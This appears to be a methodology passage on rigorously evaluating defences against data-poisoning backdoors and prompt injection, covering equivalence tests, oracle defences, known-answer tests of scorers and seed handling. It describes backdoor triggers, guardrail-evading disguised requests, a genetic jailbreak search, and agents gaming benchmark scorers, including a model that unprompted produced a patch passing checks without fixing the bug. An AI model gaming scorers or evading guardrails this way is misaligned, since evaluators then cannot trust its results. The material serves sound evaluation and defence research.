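Ten runs and two means leave eight degrees of freedom, so a 90% interval extends 1.86 standard errors, or 0.24 points, to either side of the observed difference.

Next, the tester must set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, before seeing the results. A margin of 0.5 points is reasonable if the benchmark will compare defences whose performance losses differ by a point or more. The oracle passes if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5, which here requires an observed difference below about 0.26 in either direction. If the two groups have the same true mean, the oracle passes about 93% of the time.

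The calculation leaves out the error from having a limited number of test images because all ten models are tested on the same images. The usual formula for that error estimates how much accuracy would vary with a fresh set of test images. For a model with 93% accuracy on 10,000 images, it gives 0.26 percentage points, which is more than the variation between seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out this case for a sentiment benchmark with a fixed test set. Including the extra term would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20 for no benefit.

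### Why "no significant difference" is too weak

Many papers would instead run an ordinary significance test and count a non-significant difference as a match. An oracle then passes more easily when the experiment is worse, with fewer runs or noisier results. With two runs per group and the same standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of up to 0.86 points is non-significant at the 5% level. With five runs and a standard deviation of a full point, the limit is 1.46.

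The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the groups differ by at least the margin δ, so the tester has to show that the difference is smaller. This requires rejecting two one-sided hypotheses, one for each direction. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding the 90% confidence interval inside ±δ, which is the rule in the example.

Knopov and Shvai describe a real case in which two training methods, with two runs each, had average scores within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalence margin was 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the data were compatible with equality and also with differences several times the margin. Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that reaching an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method even if the methods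 were exactly equal.

Their formula for the number of runs per group is

n ≥ 2s²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where z₁ = 1.64 for a test at the 5% level and z₂ = 1.28 for an 80% chance of passing when the groups are equal. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 it gives three runs, which Knopov and Shvai would raise to five because the formula is unreliable below that. A margin of 0.2 points needs 18 runs. Someone who wants to measure fine-tuning's tare of 0.13 points would need a tighter margin still.

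The weak point is s, which the tester has to estimate from a few runs. Knopov and Shvai tested this on a public collection of a thousand networks that differ only in seed. When they used five pilot runs per method to plan for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the final experiments showed it only 60% to 66% of the time. Planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance raised this to between 78% and 80%, but required more runs.

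A margin chosen after seeing the interval proves little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes such margins as bounds on how large an effect could be, not as equivalence. Where the right margin is debatable, *Replication of "null results"* (2023) suggests showing how the conclusion changes over a range of margins.

### An oracle that lands 2.5 points low

Suppose the oracle models in the example average 2.5 points below the reduced clean models. That gap is about 20 standard errors, so the choice of seeds cannot explain it. The attack success rate is the first thing to check.

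If the attack success rate is still high after an oracle defence, the list of poisoned pictures probably doesn't match the data. For example, a harness may record the positions of the poisoned pictures, shuffle the training set and then delete the pictures now at those positions. If 2,500 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, this deletes 2,500 pictures more or less at random, of which only 125 on average are poisoned. The other 2,375 poisoned pictures stay in a set of 47,500, so the poisoning rate is still 5%. The tester can catch this before training by checking that every remaining picture has the same hash as its clean original.

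If an oracle defence has lower accuracy than the clean model but the same attack success rate, the poison is gone and something else has lowered the accuracy. A different training schedule could easily be the cause. When Xu and colleagues swapped BackdoorBench's schedules, the one with a learning rate that never decays left the accuracy of clean twins 2.6 to 2.7 points lower, so an oracle trained from the wrong configuration file would lose about this much. The learning rate in the last epoch shows whether the wrong schedule was used.

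Altered preprocessing gives the same symptoms. The oracle may read pictures that the harness saved in a compressed format, or skip the random crops and flips that the clean run used. Comparing the pixel values of one picture after it passes through each pipeline will show the first fault, and the second is visible in the configuration. A restoring oracle can also fail if it restores the original pictures, which removes the trigger, but leaves the attacker's 2,500 wrong labels.

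One extra run separates faults in the list from faults in the training path. The tester gives the oracle clean data and an empty list, so the oracle has nothing to remove and should reproduce the clean run exactly. If this model is also 2.5 points low, the list did not cause the gap.

### Symptoms over five runs

The oracle is a fifth run, in addition to the four in the previous section. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

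| Clean | Clean with defence | Attacked | Attacked with oracle | Attacked with defence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.5 / 1 | 92.5 / 1 | 92 / 97 | 93.5 / 1 | 91.5 / 3 | The harness is sound and the defence works |
| 93.5 / 1 | 92.5 / 1 | 92 / 97 | 92 / 97 | 91.5 / 3 | The oracle's list is wrong, or the harness ignores it |
| 93.5 / 1 | 92.5 / 1 | 92 / 97 | 91 / 1 | 91.5 / 3 | The oracle follows another recipe or leaves wrong labels |
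| 93.5 / 1 | 75 / 1 | 92 / 97 | 93.5 / 1 | 74 / 2 | The defence damages any model |
| 93.5 / 100 | 92.5 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 93.5 / 100 | 91.5 / 100 | The scorer counts every trial as a success |
| 93.5 / 1 | 92.5 / 1 | 93.5 / 1 | 93.5 / 1 | 92.5 / 1 | The poison never entered the training data |
| 93.5 / 1 | 92.5 / 1 | 92 / 1 | 93.5 / 1 | 91.5 / 1 | The trigger is missing at test time |

In the last row, the oracle passes because it matches the clean model on both measures, even though the harness never pastes the trigger onto the test pictures. Comparing the two runs cannot reveal this fault because both share it. The undefended attack's success rate of 1% does reveal a problem, since it means the defence had nothing to stop. The attacked model's lower accuracy suggests that the training data was poisoned correctly and the model learned from it, and a single saved test picture would show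 that the trigger is absent.

Some shared faults leave the attack success rate looking normal. With BackdoorBench's WaNet schedule, for example, a restoring oracle would have matched its clean twin perfectly even though both were undertrained. A match supports the premise that only the defence differs between the runs, but it doesn't show that their shared recipe is good.

### Deleting a prompt injection

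For an agent, the oracle removes the injected text from each tool's output before the agent reads it. The harness inserted that text, so the oracle can search for the exact string. This requires no retraining, so it is one of the checks that take the least compute.

An oracle that deletes injected text can give very different results from one that restores the original content. In the AgentDojo task where the injection overwrites a bill, deletion leaves the bill empty, while putting the original items back returns the task to its benign form. The difference in utility between the two oracles measures the damage that no filter could repair.

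After restoration, the agent's first view of the email or bill should match the benign run character for character, and the harness can check this without calling a model. Comparing utility is much less precise because agents vary from run to run. If an agent completes 80% of 100 tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 5.7 percentage points. Repeated runs and a task-by-task comparison can reduce this error, but a text comparison will still detect smaller faults.

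Any remaining attack success has one of a few causes. The injected text may have reached the agent by a second route, such as an email preview or a search result, or the scorer may be counting legitimate actions as attacks, as the tool-name scorer that Shaw audited would.

### An oracle with partial knowledge

All of this assumes that the oracle has the complete answer. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied one that has less. It receives the true centre of each class, meaning the average position of genuine examples, but no list of poisoned ones. It discards every training example that lies too far from the centre of its labelled class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. With μ_y for the centre of class y and μ_₋y for the centre of the other class, it keeps an example x only if

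‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_₋y⟩| ≤ s_y

The first condition keeps only examples inside a sphere around the centre. The second keeps only those within a slab, measured along the line between the two centres. An attacker who knows the thresholds r_y and s_y can place poison just inside them, so some poison survives and the trained model may not match the clean one.

What this oracle offers is a bound on the damage. Let the attacker add poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any fixed classifier θ, the attacker does best by putting all the poison at the permitted point with the largest loss. The training loss that the attacker can force is therefore at most

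U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any permitted point)

The smallest value of U over all classifiers gives the tightest bound. Steinhardt and colleagues search for it by repeatedly finding the worst permitted point for the current classifier, then adjusting the classifier to that point. These points also form a real attack, which gives a minimum for the damage an attacker can do. The bound carries over to new data if training loss is a good guide to test loss and if the filter discards few clean examples that matter.

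In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, none of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% added poison, and the certified upper limit was 7%. The same kind of oracle defence failed on IMDB reviews, where just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The review data has 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to sentiment, which makes it easier for an attacker to build harmful examples close to the centre.

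They then replaced the true centres with centres computed from the poisoned data, the only data a real defender would have. With 30% poison, the error on the digits rose to 40%, because the attacker could now move the filter by moving the centres. With 5% poison or less, the digits were still safe.

So the IMDB oracle's failure to match the clean model is a finding about this type of filter, not a sign of a faulty harness. It is also bad news for filters that use estimated centres, because "if even an oracle can be attacked, then we should be worried". The good result on digits carries over much less well to a real defender, as the jump from 4% to 40% shows. Anyone who reports an oracle should state exactly what information it had, since that determines whether a gap from the clean model is a bug.

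### Retraining as the standard in machine unlearning

Research on machine unlearning has long used a removing oracle as its standard. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the idea to Cao and Yang in 2015 and describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those examples. Retraining for every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers use the retrained model to judge methods that need less. Where even one retraining is infeasible, as with many language models, *Position* (2026) asks authors to name the substitute they compare against.

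*Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes the influence of unreliable people's video clips from a model that rates engagement, calls this reference "oracle retraining". The oracle keeps the same network, preprocessing and training procedure and leaves out only the flagged clips. The paper explains that bad predictions on the forgotten people are not enough to show success, because an update can ruin those predictions without bringing the model any closer to the retrained one. Similarly, a backdoor defence can lower the attack success rate by wrecking the model, without bringing it any closer to the clean one.

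Unlearning researchers have also used the oracle to test their own scoring methods. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models to study the deletion of single examples. They applied a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The attack missed many of the deletions, even though the models had been retrained without those examples. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when given more of the network's internal activations. In a test of an unlearning method, these misses would have been attributed to the method.

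A fixed pass mark can also be unreliable. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tested a threshold for whether a language model still holds the facts it should keep. A model that held those facts by construction failed in 41 of 45 cases. This is a reason for backdoor benchmarks to compare the oracle with a clean run rather than with a fixed number such as 95% accuracy.

Two models can be similar on one measure and differ on another. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found that unlearning moved 78% of healthy models closer to the retrained model in accuracy scores but 94% of them further from it in internal activations. The difference in activations matters for defences such as fine-pruning, which choose neurons by their activations. A single retrained model is also an unreliable reference, and *Erased, but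 Not Gone* (2026) uses a population of retrained models.

Retraining stops being the standard when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small white trigger to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, then retrained after deleting different shares of the poison. Retraining gave the best result of any method when all the poison was deleted, but no improvement when less than 80% was identified. Even at 80%, the remaining 100 pictures, or 0.2% of the training data, could still sustain the backdoor. An oracle with a slightly incomplete list may therefore appear to have no effect.

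Retraining is an upper bound for filters only if the list of known poison is complete. With a partial list, it may do worse than a deployable method. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the known poison, removed the same backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, though it lowered accuracy by about nine points. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that full retraining with a partial list healed 40.68% of the poison, against 93.72% for the method it proposes.

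### Undeclared oracles

Some defences use the true answer but are not labelled as oracles. BackdoorBench's version of ANP is one, because it chooses its pruning threshold by attack success on the test set. Measuring that requires images containing the trigger, which a real defender does not have. Xu and colleagues had predicted that a rule without this information would change the measured harm to a clean model by less than a point, but on WaNet the harm rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points.

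A defender can choose such settings without oracle information. Goel and colleagues, for example, gave equal weight to accuracy on held-out data and to the share of known poisoned examples whose label changes after unlearning. A defender who has found some of the poison can calculate both.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a less obvious case in tests of guardrails, which are models that screen requests before a chatbot answers them. The attacker disguises a harmful request, for example as a programming exercise. The benchmark stores both the disguised text and the plain request, and an evaluator can pass either one to the guardrail. In real use, a guardrail would receive only the disguised text.

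When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal message and the chatbot never answers. Zhang and colleagues could therefore count its blocks by matching that message exactly and attribute every other refusal to the chatbot. They tested one text guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two open models, with 100 requests per setting.

| What the guardrail reads | Guardrail's blocks | Chatbot's own refusals | Guardrail's share |
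|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the first result by putting the request in an image, which a text guardrail cannot read. The last result is an undeclared oracle. All three settings would probably appear in a results table as "with WildGuard".

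The choice also changes the apparent benefit. The guardrail seemed to lower the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points with the plain request, but by 9 to 20 points with the text the attacker sent. The share of refusals does not measure this benefit, since the chatbot might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway.

A second defence, ECSO, rewrites an answer after describing any attached picture in words. Its largest measured effect shrank from 63 points to 3 and was no longer significant. Zhang and colleagues had expected the plain request to help the stage that judges whether an answer is harmful, but it made no difference there. It mattered in the stage that writes the new answer, where the model was replying to an undisguised harmful request, so the test had replaced the attack with an easier one. A third defence, which paraphrases the request and takes a majority vote,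 gained nothing from the plain request. On one type of disguise, it cut attack success from 57% to 2% with or without it.

The mistake came mainly from the design of ECSO's released code rather than from carelessness. The code fills every stage from a single prompt field, so it cannot keep the two texts apart. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other harnesses and a widely used benchmark and found that several made the same mistake easy, but they could not identify another published figure that it had inflated.

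A harness can guard against this by storing the true answers separately from the data it passes to the defence. To test an existing harness, the evaluator can blank out the plain request, the poison flags or the test-set attack scores and run the defence again with the same seed. A deployable defence will give the same result. If the result changes or the code crashes, the defence was using the answer and should be listed under "oracle" in the table.

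## Testing the scorer on cases with known answers

An ordinary benchmark run doesn't test the scorer. If the scorer mistakes a harmless payment for an attack, the harness counts another success and continues. When researchers do notice an odd result, they tend to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, found 28 faults in its own automatic checks, 24 of which rejected correct work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

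Known-answer tests can expose such faults. A tester can give the scorer a finished trial whose outcome is certain and check whether it reports that outcome. The binarization test applies the same idea to attacks by planting an adversarial example for the attack to find.

### A solution that must pass and an idle agent that must fail

The reference-solution control is a scripted run that carries out the task exactly, and the scorer must pass it. If the scorer fails this run, either the scorer is too strict or the task is impossible in the environment provided. The do-nothing control takes no action, and the scorer must fail it. If the scorer passes it, either the scorer is too lenient or the goal was already met at the start.

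In a prompt-injection benchmark, the tester can write a script that sends money to the attacker's account and check that the scorer counts this as a successful attack. A scorer that never reports an attack would fail this test, even though it would score an idle agent correctly. Such a scorer would make a useless defence look perfect, so a benchmark that tests its scorer only on an idle agent would miss the most important error.

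The do-nothing control has still revealed a serious problem in τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Some of the airline requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because the scorer gave an empty response the same credit as a refusal. The paper also recommends an automatic solver for every task, to serve as the reference solution.

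A scorer can pass both controls and still be wrong. The scorer that Shaw audited judged attacks by tool name alone, so it would pass both by counting a scripted theft as an attack and not counting an idle agent. The tester therefore also needs near misses, such as an honest run that uses the same tool as the theft, or a run in which the agent announces a transfer but doesn't make one.

### Eight checks on the τ-bench scorer

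Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested the τ-bench scorer as a piece of software in its own right. The scorer compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one that the reference solution would have produced. It also checks that the agent's replies contain certain required text. To work out the correct database, it has to carry out the reference solution, and it does so in the same database that it is grading. Five of Chen's checks, called invariants, test whether scoring leaves the evidence intact:

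- Calling the scorer does not change the database.
- Scoring an episode twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which the harness scores episodes.
- If the scorer crashes partway, it restores the database and reports the error.
- After the conversation ends, the database still holds what the agent left, and nobody has added actions to the record.

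The other three checks run the scorer on cases with known answers. The scorer must pass the reference solution. It must fail an agent that does nothing and an agent that outputs the required text without making the required changes. It must also accept an approved alternative spelling of the required text.

Chen then planted faults in the scorer to see whether the checks would detect them. Software testers have long used this method, called mutation testing, on ordinary programs. Chen wrote 21 faulty scorers in seven classes and tried each on τ-bench's shop and airline domains and on an artificial domain, for a total of 63 combinations. In six of these, Chen's probes showed no difference between the faulty scorer's behaviour and the original's. The table covers the other 57. Its last column names the check, if any, that was the only one to detect some of the faults.

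| Planted fault | Combinations | Indispensable check |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer changes the database and never restores it | 9 | Do-nothing agent |
| It restores the database only if scoring succeeds | 9 | Crash partway |
| It restores the database but not the record of actions | 9 | None |
| The verdict depends on the scoring order | 9 | Scoring order |
| The scorer passes every episode | 9 | Do-nothing agent |
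| It ignores the database | 7 | Do-nothing agent |
| It rejects alternative spellings of the required text | 5 | Alternative spelling |

The checks detected 54 of the 57 faulty scorers, with at least one detection in every class on every target, and raised no false alarm on a correct scorer. They missed the same faulty scorer on each of the three targets. That scorer suppressed its own errors, so the check for crashes had nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable".

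The reference solution is missing from the last column because none of the seven fault classes is a scorer that rejects everything. A reference solution would expose that fault at once.

### The reference solution left in the database

The first fault in the table was real. τ-bench's scoring function took a fingerprint of the agent's database, reset the database, and replayed the reference solution to get the correct fingerprint, but it did not restore the agent's version afterward. The verdict was still correct because the function had taken the agent's fingerprint before the reset. τ-bench's own runner uses that verdict and does not read the database again, so the fault did not affect its results.

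After each conversation ended, Chen's harness read the database again to score the episode separately. By then the database already held the reference solution, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. Chen calls this an integration failure, in which the unsafe side effect came from τ-bench and the second reading came from Chen's own harness. Chen does not claim that τ-bench inflates its own scores.

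The fault had affected an archive of 4,320 episodes, of which 4,194 had passed the database check. Chen could not run them again, because the company serving the models offered neither a fixed seed nor fixed model versions. But the archive contained every tool call, so Chen replayed the calls against a clean database. This time, only 2,883 episodes passed. Overall success, which also depends on the required text, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

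The replay seems sound. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the archived ones character for character. In 137 episodes the agent had reached the step limit, which bypassed the faulty code, and all 137 kept their original verdicts. No episode changed from failure to success.

| Agent | Original success | Corrected success | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
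| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third in the corrected figures. Its original lead of 0.28 points was too small to be meaningful, but it now trails Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6. The corrected figures do not show which of the top two models is better. They also cover only 30 tasks, so they are better evidence about the scorer than about the models.

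Like the customer service benchmark, AgentDojo and similar security benchmarks judge an agent by the final state of a mock environment. Suppose the utility check in such a benchmark left the environment in the state produced by the reference solution to the user's task. The security check would then find a correctly paid bill and no stolen money, and the harness would report an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for any agent. Nothing suggests that AgentDojo has this fault. Scoring a few finished trials twice, and running the two checks in both orders, would reveal it in any benchmark without another model call.

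These checks need access to the scorer's internals. Chen tried them on a second agent benchmark but could not measure anything, because that benchmark builds the reference solution's final state only inside its own run loop. An outside tester therefore could not construct a trial that was certain to be correct.

### Before the fix and after it

In some security benchmarks, agents must find or repair vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker can use. The known answers here come from the vulnerable and fixed versions of the program. A test for the flaw must detect it in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one.

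Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, built 250 repair tasks by adding new vulnerabilities to real open-source programs. They accept a task only if the unmodified program fails and a reference patch passes, which are the do-nothing and reference-solution controls in another form. As they point out, a working exploit proves itself, but a repair does not. Take a file server that lets outsiders read private files. An agent could stop the exploit by disabling downloads altogether, and the server would then be secure and useless. The score is therefore a product:

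R = S × F

S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits, and F is 1 if the program's ordinary functions still pass their tests. The unmodified server has S = 0 and F = 1, the server without downloads has S = 1 and F = 0, and both score zero. F has the same role as clean accuracy in a backdoor benchmark.

Reference patches can make a scorer too strict, because a correct repair may look quite different from the reference. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges examine patches, then reviewed the cases where the judges and the scorer disagreed. As a result, they added tests for incomplete repairs and replaced tests that assumed the structure of the reference patch. The final scores did not use the judges' verdicts. On those scores, the best agent repaired 67% of the tasks per attempt.

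It is harder to confirm that a test fails on faulty code and passes on repaired code when the fault depends on timing. If a bug appears in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, while ten independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. For *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 60 ordinary bugs, not security flaws, from systems that run across several computers. They required each test to fail reliably on the faulty code and pass reliably on the repaired code, and dropped any test that was still unstable after five rounds of improvement. They also searched for tests that checked for one particular fix instead of correct behaviour.

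A scorer that hasn't been tested on cases without the vulnerability can report one that isn't there. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Bo Chen, 2026) audited 102 published vulnerability reproductions. When 30 cases that had produced a sign of a vulnerability, such as a crash, were rerun on a repaired version of the software, 20 still produced it. One script for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL crashed the vulnerable version only because it passed an empty value, which crashes the fixed version too. In a separate check with harmless input, a vulnerability was still reported in 7 of 19 cases.

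Bo Chen estimates that the built-in scorers recognised 60% of real successes and correctly rejected 45% of failures. If r is the true success rate, such a scorer reports on average

0.60r + 0.55(1 − r)

The result lies between 55% and 60% for any value of r, so readers can learn almost nothing about the true rate from the reported one. The estimates come from small samples from a single benchmark, but anyone who has tested a scorer on cases with known answers can put that scorer's error rates into the same formula.

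Testing an exploit on the repaired version can also produce a wrong verdict. In a Linux case from *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), the repaired version still crashed because of a neighbouring bug, so a strict before-and-after rule rejected a valid exploit. The benchmark now also runs the latest version of the program. *PoCo* (2025) warns of the opposite error, in which a patch happens to block an exploit that never reached the flaw, and the scorer accepts it. *P2Patch* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for timeouts and failed builds, which a scorer with only two verdicts could count as successful repairs.

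### A check that could not fail

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) tests whether models can repair navigation software for robots. The harness compiles each patch and uses it to drive a simulated robot. Many early tasks required only that the robot avoid collisions, so a robot that never moved would pass. Tuzikov predicted that a patch could pass this way without fixing the bug, and confirmed it with a simulated robot that moved only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. A model later produced the same kind of patch without being prompted to. The benchmark now also requires the robot to complete a normal mission.

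A reviewer then found that it was mathematically impossible for any scoring rules to fail the main check on them. Every set of rules tested had passed, and each pass had looked like evidence that the rules were sound. Running the check on one set of rules that should fail would have exposed the fault.

Later, a change to the software cut the connection to the robot's sensors. For about a day, every episode recorded only zeros while the robot drove normally. Two safety checks let the data through because they read the log files without looking at the sensor values. The harness now confirms that the readings vary before it uses them. A prompt injection harness could check its traces similarly, since a hundred real trials are unlikely to produce a hundred identical or empty tool outputs.

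### Agents that manipulate the scorer and simulators that drop actions

Idle agents and honest mistakes are easy cases for a scorer, but a capable agent may look for a way to raise its score without doing the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches benchmarks for such opportunities. BenchJack examined ten popular agent benchmarks, reported 219 flaws, and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. The most damaging flaws were general. The agent and the scorer often shared an environment, or the scorer accepted results that the agent could have written.

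A do-nothing agent would not reveal these flaws, because it never touches the scorer. Wang and colleagues recommend running the do-nothing control on every task, keeping the scorer outside the agent's environment, and attacking the whole evaluation before release. On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks open to manipulation from nearly all to under 10%. On the other benchmarks, a patch usually stopped the original attack, but BenchJack then found another.

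*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits CAGE Challenge 4, a simulator for comparing automated defenders of computer networks. It reports that the simulator silently discards any order sent to an agent still busy with an earlier one. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point for it. The benchmark's record shows the agent as idle and omits the order.

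The two main published defenders avoid this by waiting until an agent is free before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues removed this wait from one of them, its score fell by 146 points per episode, although it carried out the same actions. A known-answer test could find this fault by comparing two short runs that execute the same actions, where one run also sends extra orders to a busy agent. The fault had also affected three of Rice and colleagues' earlier conclusions about the value of a supervisor, which weakened or disappeared once they held each order until the agent was free.

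### Faults that nobody planted

Known-answer tests catch the faults that someone thought to test for. Junjie Chen says that 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults, because the same person designed the faults and the checks. A reference solution has a similar weakness. If one programmer misreads the task and writes both the solution and the scorer, both will contain the same mistake and the control will pass.

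Other evidence can reveal errors that the tester did not anticipate. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends examining the scorer when several separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the scorer, though the models that wrote them may share a mistake. A person can also label a random sample of real trials and compare the labels with the scorer's verdicts. If all 100 verdicts in a sample are correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on the scorer's error rate is about 3%. Planted cases cannot provide this estimate because they are not a random sample of real trials.

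Repairs are also difficult to score because a patch can hide the symptom without fixing the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) notes that a test with one crashing input cannot distinguish a thorough fix from one that only blocks that input. Its scorer tries other crashing inputs and many harmless ones. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch can still pass every replayed attack while the flaw remains reachable by another route.

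Tuzikov measured this problem by writing a fake repair for each of 11 robot bugs. Each fake suppressed the failure without fixing its cause, and the scorer accepted all 11. The scorer also accepted five correct repairs that differed from the reference patches, a result that would have seemed reassuring if the fakes had not been tested. A statistical comparison of the same recordings rejected four fakes and no correct repairs. A looser threshold rejected seven fakes but also one correct repair.

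The fakes that remained undetected produced the same harness records as real repairs. Some differed only in the program's internal state, such as which setting the robot actually used. No scoring rule can separate two trials with identical records, so catching these fakes would require the harness to record more of that state.

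## Fixed random seeds and what they leave unfixed

With a fixed seed, a defended and an undefended run can start from the same weights and use the same poisoned images, which supports the assumption that only the defence differs between them. But a seed controls only the numbers drawn from its own generator, and a researcher who repeats a run exactly learns nothing about the result another seed would have given.

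### What a seed can govern

A security experiment may draw random numbers for many purposes.

| Purpose | What the random draw determines |
|---|---|
| Target choice | The picture, request or task that the attack aims at |
| Poison selection | The training examples that the attacker alters |
| Weight initialisation | The network's starting weights |
| Data order | The shuffling of the training set, and often the random crops and flips |
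| Attack restarts | The points from which the attacker's search begins |
| Clean subset | The trusted examples that the defender receives |
| Output sampling | The words that a language model picks from its likely continuations |

Many harnesses use one global seed for all random draws, so an extra draw in one run shifts every later draw in that run. With seed 42, Python's standard generator starts with 0.64, 0.03, 0.28, 0.22. Suppose the undefended run uses 0.64 for its first weight and 0.03 for its second. The defended run first draws a number to pick a trusted picture, so it uses 0.03 for its first weight and 0.28 for its second. The two runs end up with different starting weights and a different data order despite having the same seed.

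The remedy is to use a separate random number generator for each purpose. The harness can join a master seed, a purpose and a trial number into a label such as "42/data-order/trial-7", then hash it to get the seed. The data order in trial 7 then stays the same however many random numbers the defence uses. The hash should be a fixed one such as SHA-256, because Python's built-in hash of a string changes between sessions by default. Separate seeds also let researchers vary one source of randomness at a time to see how much it affects the results.

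### Repeating, pairing and varying

Researchers reuse every seed to repeat a run, for example when looking for a bug. To pair two arms of an experiment, such as an attack with and without a defence, they use the same seeds for whatever the arms have in common. They have to change the seeds to estimate how much results vary, because ten runs with identical seeds count as only one observation.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested an attack that makes barely visible changes to a small share of the training pictures, so that a network trained on them gives one chosen target picture the attacker's label. They drew ten random cases, each with its own target picture, classes and pictures to poison. For each case they made one poisoned training set and, on CIFAR-10, trained eight networks on it, each from new starting weights. They reran competing methods with the same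 seeds, so every method was tested on the same ten cases.

They also tuned the attack on one range of CIFAR-10 seeds and reported results on another. Their paper lists the classes and target images that the evaluation seeds produced, so others can rebuild the cases without the same random number generator. They still advise later researchers to draw new cases, because methods developed on these ten could overfit to them.

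The error bars depend on both the number of cases and the number of networks trained per case. In one test, a simpler version of the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, with a standard error of 12.3 percentage points, which Geiping and colleagues calculated from the ten case averages. Treating the 80 networks as independent would have given only 5.2 points, which is too small because some targets are much easier to attack than others. These figures imply that about 60% of the variance lies between cases. Training more networks per case would therefore hardly reduce the standard error, while spreading the same 80 networks over 20 cases would reduce it to about 9 points.

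### Why a shared seed may not narrow the interval

If arms A and B each run with the same n seeds, the standard error of the difference between their means is

SE = √[ (s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B) / n ]

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations across seeds and ρ is the correlation between the paired results. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 points and there are five seeds. With ρ = 0.9 the standard error is 0.04 points, but with ρ = 0 it is 0.13, the same as for unpaired runs.

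Sharing a seed often leaves the correlation ρ near zero because training amplifies small differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. Poisoning changes far more than one bit, which probably explains why Xu and colleagues found that pairing clean and poisoned models by seed did not narrow their intervals. With five pairs and no correlation, pairing makes a 95% interval 20% wider, because the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five.

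Sharing the targets or tasks is usually more useful, because a hard task tends to stay hard in both arms of a comparison. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked the open model Vicuna-7B with a genetic search, which recombines and mutates introductory sentences until the model complies with a harmful request. They ran three searches for each of 100 requests without a defence, and three with a defence that queries the model on several garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 65%. In 43 of the 300 attempts the attack succeeded only without the defence, and in 15 only with it.

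Comparing the two rates as independent samples gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference, while matching the attempts request by request gives 2.5 points. Each search had its own seed, so the reduction came from sharing the requests and from starting the defended searches with prompts that the undefended searches had found. Both standard errors are somewhat too small because both calculations assume that the three attempts at each request are independent.

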